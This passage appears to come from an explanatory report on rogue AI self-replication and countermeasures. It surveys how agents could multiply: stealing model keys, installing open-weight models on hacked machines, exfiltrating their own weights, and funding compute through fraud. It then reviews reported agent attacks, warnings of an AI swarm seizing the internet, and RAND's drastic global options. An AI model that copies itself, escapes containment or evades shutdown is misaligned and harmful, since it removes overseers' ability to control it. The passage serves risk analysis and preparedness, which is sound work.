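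Crawley and Tanaka list several ways agents could increase their numbers, some easier for defenders to undo than others. Agents might steal the keys that let customers use a commercial model, but the provider can cancel those keys. They might break into computers and install an open-weight model, which no provider can switch off. Or they might secretly copy their own weights out of the developer's systems, and once those weights are on outside machines, they are as hard to recover as published ones.

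Published weights are hard to eliminate because nobody has a complete list of the people who hold them. The 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B fit on an ordinary portable drive, and a drive in a drawer sends no traffic that defenders could detect. If 10,000 people each had a copy of a model and 99.9% of them deleted it, ten copies would remain, and one is enough to make as many more as anyone wants. Most holders would also have no reason to delete a model they use for ordinary work.

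A company that hosts models can remove a dangerous one from its site, which makes new copies harder to get, but it can't delete the files that people have already downloaded. Laws against possession would have similar limits. In practice, defenders would have to aim for a state in which no dangerous copies are running and any new outbreak stays below the threshold, and then maintain their protection for as long as the files exist.

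### Can anyone remove it?

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication considered agents that earn money, for instance through online fraud, and use it to pay for computing power. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth, and thought that agents spread over many small, hidden groups of processors might be very hard to shut down. The 2026 experiments, in which AI systems broke into machines and installed working copies of themselves, have since made the copying more plausible. But they tested theft of computing power, not whether agents could earn enough to pay for it.

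When agents buy computing power, the sellers can check their customers, and a large operation is easier to notice than a small one. Defenders could therefore limit the size of a rogue population even if they never found its last members. Whether that would be enough depends on how the population grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's model the remaining agents would die out, but copies that spread well without help would come back as soon as defenders eased the pressure.

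The best-known recent warning is from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he published it on 12 September 2026, in an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. He started from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the passages in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet" and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

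Several security specialists told Sabin this was unrealistic. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of many separate networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not explained how it would happen. Sabin adds that OpenAI's agents had attacked during a hacking test with their safety filters off. Others were more worried, including Jack Nelson of Ivanti, who thought thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

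A small botnet can persist, though the critics mostly address how large one could get. Mozi has survived for years on little more than ten thousand devices. A replicating AI could fall far short of taking over the internet and still be very hard to eradicate.

Lee is optimistic because providers of commercial models can watch for abuse and cut off an attacker, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model instead still has to find processors to run it. The evidence so far supports only part of this argument. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on threats, told Axios that some attackers had switched to open models after Claude's safeguards got in their way. The cost of computing limits how many copies an attacker can run, but a small population may cost very little, and stolen processors cost the attacker nothing.

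At the other extreme, some measures are meant for an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

One option is to damage electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear detonations. This comes closest to removing all copies at once, but Vermeer considers it highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can predict its effect on real computers. His rough example requires about 150 detonations to affect a tenth of the world's land. The detonations would also cripple power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could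 mistake them for an attack. The AI might return from shielded machines or backups.

Shutting down the internet would cut the links between machines but leave every copy running. Vermeer finds that the network has too many alternative routes to be shut down completely, and that the attempt would badly disrupt essential services. Even a complete shutdown would have to last until the infected machines were cleaned, which could take months. If some owners never clean theirs, the outbreak can resume when the connections return.

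A more precise option is to send out specialised AI programs to find and disable the rogue system. They would resemble Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster but overloaded many networks in the process. Vermeer considers this speculative because the programs might fail against a sophisticated opponent or escape control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. He considered only drastic global measures and deliberately left out local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, which he expects to be essential. Local measures would also be much less disruptive against a replicating AI that depends on a limited number of powerful machines.

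Any response has to begin with knowing what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents around the world. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack before deciding on an international response. A government that blames another country might withhold the cooperation needed to clean machines abroad.

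RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a system, and that governments help protect model weights from theft. Containment can stop running copies, and protecting the weights keeps stored copies from multiplying. The weights must be protected before a theft or public release, because no later measure can reliably retrieve the files.
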